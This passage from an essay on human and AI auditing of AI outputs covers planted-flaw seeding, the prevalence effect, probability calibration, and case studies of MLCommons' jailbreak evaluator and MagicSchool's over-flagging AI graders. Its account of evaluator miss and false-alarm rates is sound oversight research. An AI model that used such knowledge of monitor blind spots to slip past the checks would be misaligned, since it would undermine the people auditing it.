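Becker and colleagues conclude that the seeds improved sensitivity and did not just shift the criterion. The false-alarm rates alone are weak evidence for this. In a later experiment with 32 people, seeds raised the hit rate from 68 to 76 percent. If false alarms start at 1 percent, a criterion shift large enough to produce that gain would raise them only to about 1.8 percent, which a small experiment could easily miss. Eye tracking provides better evidence. With seeds, the share of targets that people missed because they never looked at them fell from 17.8 to 12.5 percent, while the share they looked at but failed to recognize did not change significantly.

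Another experiment, in which 160 people searched for either a T or an O, showed that the benefit was narrow. When every seed contained the same letter, detection of that letter improved most, and detection of the other did not improve. An auditor who keeps meeting planted arithmetic errors may therefore get no better at noticing forged citations. The flaws an organization fears most may also be ones nobody has thought to plant.

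Other results are less favorable to seeding. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but they also raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

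The test closest to real AI work took place on a platform where people compete for prizes by labeling medical images. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had 290 people look for cancerous blood cells. Two thirds of the images were new cases, and 20 percent of those were cancerous. The rest were seed images, on which people received feedback, and either 20 or 50 percent of those were cancerous.

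When 20 percent of the seeds were cancerous, participants missed about 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells among the new cases and flagged 10 to 15 percent of the healthy ones. When 50 percent were cancerous, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, as Skeptic A does. Image classifiers trained on the participants' labels showed the same pattern, so the choice of seeds affected the classifiers too.

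Some participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no. Epping and colleagues used the seeds to correct each person's estimates and then corrected the average of nine people's estimates. The correction turns a probability q into a new one, f, by the formula

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α ln[q/(1 − q)] + β,

where α spreads the estimates out or pulls them together, and β moves them all up or down. With 20 percent cancerous seeds, the corrected averages missed about 9 percent of the cancerous cells and flagged about 3 percent of the healthy ones. Majority votes among nine people who answered yes or no missed 28 percent, with somewhat fewer false alarms. This is a strong argument for asking auditors how likely a flaw is and letting the organization choose the threshold afterward.

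### The price of seeds, and where to get them

Seeding a set with flawed outputs adds to the review time. Raising the share of flawed outputs from 1 to 10 percent in a set of 10,000 means adding 1,000 flawed ones, which makes the set 10 percent longer. Raising the share to 50 percent means adding 9,800, which almost doubles the work. Someone also has to write the seeds, verify them and remove them from the results, since a planted flaw that reaches the final report would be a new error.

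Seeds let the organization measure an auditor's hit rate, which is hard to do any other way. After the trusting reader's audit, 60 flaws remain among 9,465 unflagged outputs, so a thorough recheck of 500 of them would find only about three. With 100 flawed seeds, the organization can estimate a 40 percent hit rate to within about 10 points. It also needs to plant sound outputs that look suspicious, so that it can measure false alarms.

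*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides both correct and flawed long answers in five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts have verified the answers or marked the location or nature of an error. Each of 191 hard science questions has a correct solution and a deceptive one whose first wrong step is known. Half of the solutions to 648 programming problems contain a bug, which the researchers confirmed by running tests.

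Because the location or nature of the errors is known, an organization can check whether an auditor found the actual flaw or rejected a bad answer for a bad reason. But GPT-4-era models drafted much of the flawed material, often on request, so the errors may not resemble those of a 2026 system. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that such a mismatch would reduce the benefit. The datasets are also public, so an auditor's AI assistant may be able to supply the answers. The datasets suit training and initial testing better than secret seeding. For secret seeding, an organization should use real flaws from its own past audits.

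While building the medical dataset, Recchia and colleagues accidentally tested the effect of telling reviewers a model's error rate. Clinicians judged answers from a model that was wrong on 80 percent of the questions, but the researchers told them this only for the last 170 questions. One clinician, who reviewed every question, then agreed with the model less often (57.6 percent of the time, down from 69.1) and with the answer key more often (57.6 percent, up from 45.6). A pool of other clinicians hardly changed on either measure. The researchers did not assign the message at random, and the later questions may have been clearer, so this shows only that some experts' judgments can stay much the same even after they learn that a model is usually wrong.

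### Two organizations that chose a threshold

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, uses an automated evaluator to decide whether a model has given a dangerous answer to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compares the evaluator's decisions with human labels. The evaluator, which its developers had tuned to keep misses low, missed 16.4 percent of the violations and flagged 37.9 percent of the safe responses.

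These rates give a d′ of about 1.29 and a c of about −0.33. Among 10,000 responses with 100 violations, an evaluator with these rates would catch 84 and raise about 3,750 false alarms. By the cost rule, this criterion is best only if a miss is about 150 times as bad as a false alarm. If 20 percent of the responses were violations, the ratio would be about 6.

The error rates can't have held across the whole benchmark, though. An evaluator that flags 37.9 percent of safe responses and 83.6 percent of violations must flag at least 37.9 percent of any set, but this one flagged only 18.65 percent of the responses to jailbreaks. The labeled responses were probably a different and harder mix. An organization that sets a threshold on one set of outputs should therefore remeasure the error rates on the outputs it audits.

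*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI graders at MagicSchool, a company whose AI products serve millions of teachers and students, raised so many false alarms that they overwhelmed the analysts who had to read them. Over six months, the graders reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second AI model did not confirm 94 percent of those failures. On one day, an upgrade to a grader's underlying model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97 to 11 percent, and staff had to spend time confirming that the products had not changed.

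The company rewrote its grading rules to require clear and substantial failures, chose the best model for each kind of flaw, and had many graders judge an output up to five times, with a flag only if every run failed it. This is how 21 graders did on 2,482 test cases:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were right | 0.6% | 48.9% |

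The graders found more real failures than before, whereas a higher threshold alone would have made them miss some. They also caught all 570 severe failures that the team wrote to test them, including some kinds they had previously missed up to a quarter of the time. They seem to have gained better judgment as well as a higher threshold, perhaps because of the new rules and models.

The improvement is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. Rohlfs and colleagues tuned the graders on the same 2,482 cases, and they checked the earlier flags with partly automatic rules but all the later ones by hand. The severe failures were meant to be unmistakable, so nobody knows how many moderate ones the new graders miss.

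The two organizations set nearly opposite thresholds, and both choices can be reasonable. MagicSchool's flags go to analysts who decide whether to change a product, while separate systems protect students in real time. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that the unanimous rule would be wrong for those real-time systems.

### Doubt in the search, neutrality in the verdict

Financial auditors are required to show professional skepticism, but they have long argued over how much suspicion this requires. Under the neutral interpretation, the auditor assumes managers are neither honest nor dishonest and follows the evidence. Under the stricter one, called presumptive doubt, the auditor assumes that something is wrong until the evidence shows otherwise.

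Under the cost rule, presumptive doubt amounts to inflating the base rate of flaws. An auditor who assumes that 20 percent of outputs are flawed when the true rate is 1 percent needs only about a twenty-fifth as much evidence to flag one. A neutral auditor would do the same if told that misses were 25 times as harmful as previously assumed. It is better for the organization to state openly how harmful misses are, because an auditor who believes in a false base rate will also misreport how bad the system is.

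An audit can also use a skeptical reviewer to search for flaws and a neutral one to check what the search finds. Suppose Skeptic A does the searching and passes all 1,981 flagged outputs to an adjudicator, who has the sources and enough time to judge 95 percent of flawed and sound outputs alike correctly. The final report would contain about 66 real flaws and 96 false ones. If the trusting reader did the searching, it would contain 38 real flaws and 25 false ones. The adjudicator removes most of the false alarms that a harsh searcher raises but can't recover a flaw that the searcher never flagged.

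The prevalence effect could weaken this arrangement. Only 3.5 percent of Skeptic A's flags are right, so an adjudicator who clears flag after flag may start to clear real flaws too. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Gillies and Kosovicheva in which people first picked the item most like the target and then decided whether it was one. The effect returned at the second step, so the adjudicator's queue needs seeds as well.

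Adding more readers is an alternative, but a majority vote is the wrong way to combine their judgments. Epping and colleagues analyzed data in which students missed 51 percent of cancerous cells when only 10 percent of cells were cancerous, and majority votes missed even more. If three readers like the trusting one made independent errors, a majority vote would miss 65 percent of flaws, compared with 60 percent for one reader. Following up every output that any of them flagged would miss only 22 percent, with false alarms on 14 percent of sound outputs. Both rates are better than Skeptic A's, but this approach takes three times as much reading, and real readers would gain less because they miss some of the same flaws.

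An AI grader can serve as another searcher if the auditor sees its verdict only after searching. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared people who saw the computer's marks at once with people who searched the mammogram first. Searching first reduced misses overall and did not increase false alarms. Keeping the grader's verdict on record may also give auditors a personal reason to defer to it, because wrongly overruling it would leave proof of their mistake. Recording the auditor's own verdict first should reduce that pressure.

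### Instructions for an audit

The best-supported instruction is again one that names the flaw, such as "Check every dose against the attached guideline." The evidence for this comes mainly from Braz and colleagues' experiments with code reviewers. Because auditors looking for one flaw can miss others, the organization should assign different flaws to different auditors and leave some time for open-ended reading.

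Auditors should also know how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a false alarm does harm A and a miss does harm M, they should flag an output when the chance of a flaw is at least A/(A + M). If a miss is as bad as 47 false alarms, the instruction becomes "Send us anything with at least a 2 percent chance of a dangerous error. We will spend ten minutes checking it." This wording is untested, and people may not be able to tell 2 percent from 10. It is safer to have auditors report probabilities, compare those with the results on seeds, and set the threshold centrally. Epping and colleagues' results support this for images, but applying it to text is an extrapolation.

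The evidence that seeding raises detection is moderate, and the logical case for using it to measure detection is strong. Auditors should know that some items are seeds, but not which ones. The seeds should cover many kinds of flaw, include sound outputs that look wrong, and change often. Auditors should get feedback mainly on the seeds, because constantly confirming that ordinary outputs are sound may lead them to expect no flaws.

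Auditors who use an AI grader should record their own verdict before they see the grader's. Their instructions should describe the grader's known mistakes in strong and specific terms, since Kunar and Watson's mild statement had no effect. Both recommendations come from experiments on mammograms.

The instruction "Assume that something is wrong" suits only the search, and only when a miss would do enough harm to justify the extra follow-ups. The adjudicator should be told, "Some of these flags are right and some are wrong. Decide from the source." The case for splitting the work this way rests mostly on arithmetic. To test it, an organization could randomly assign batches with the same seeds to either a split team or auditors who do both jobs, give each group the same total hours, and compare the flaws and false alarms in their final reports.
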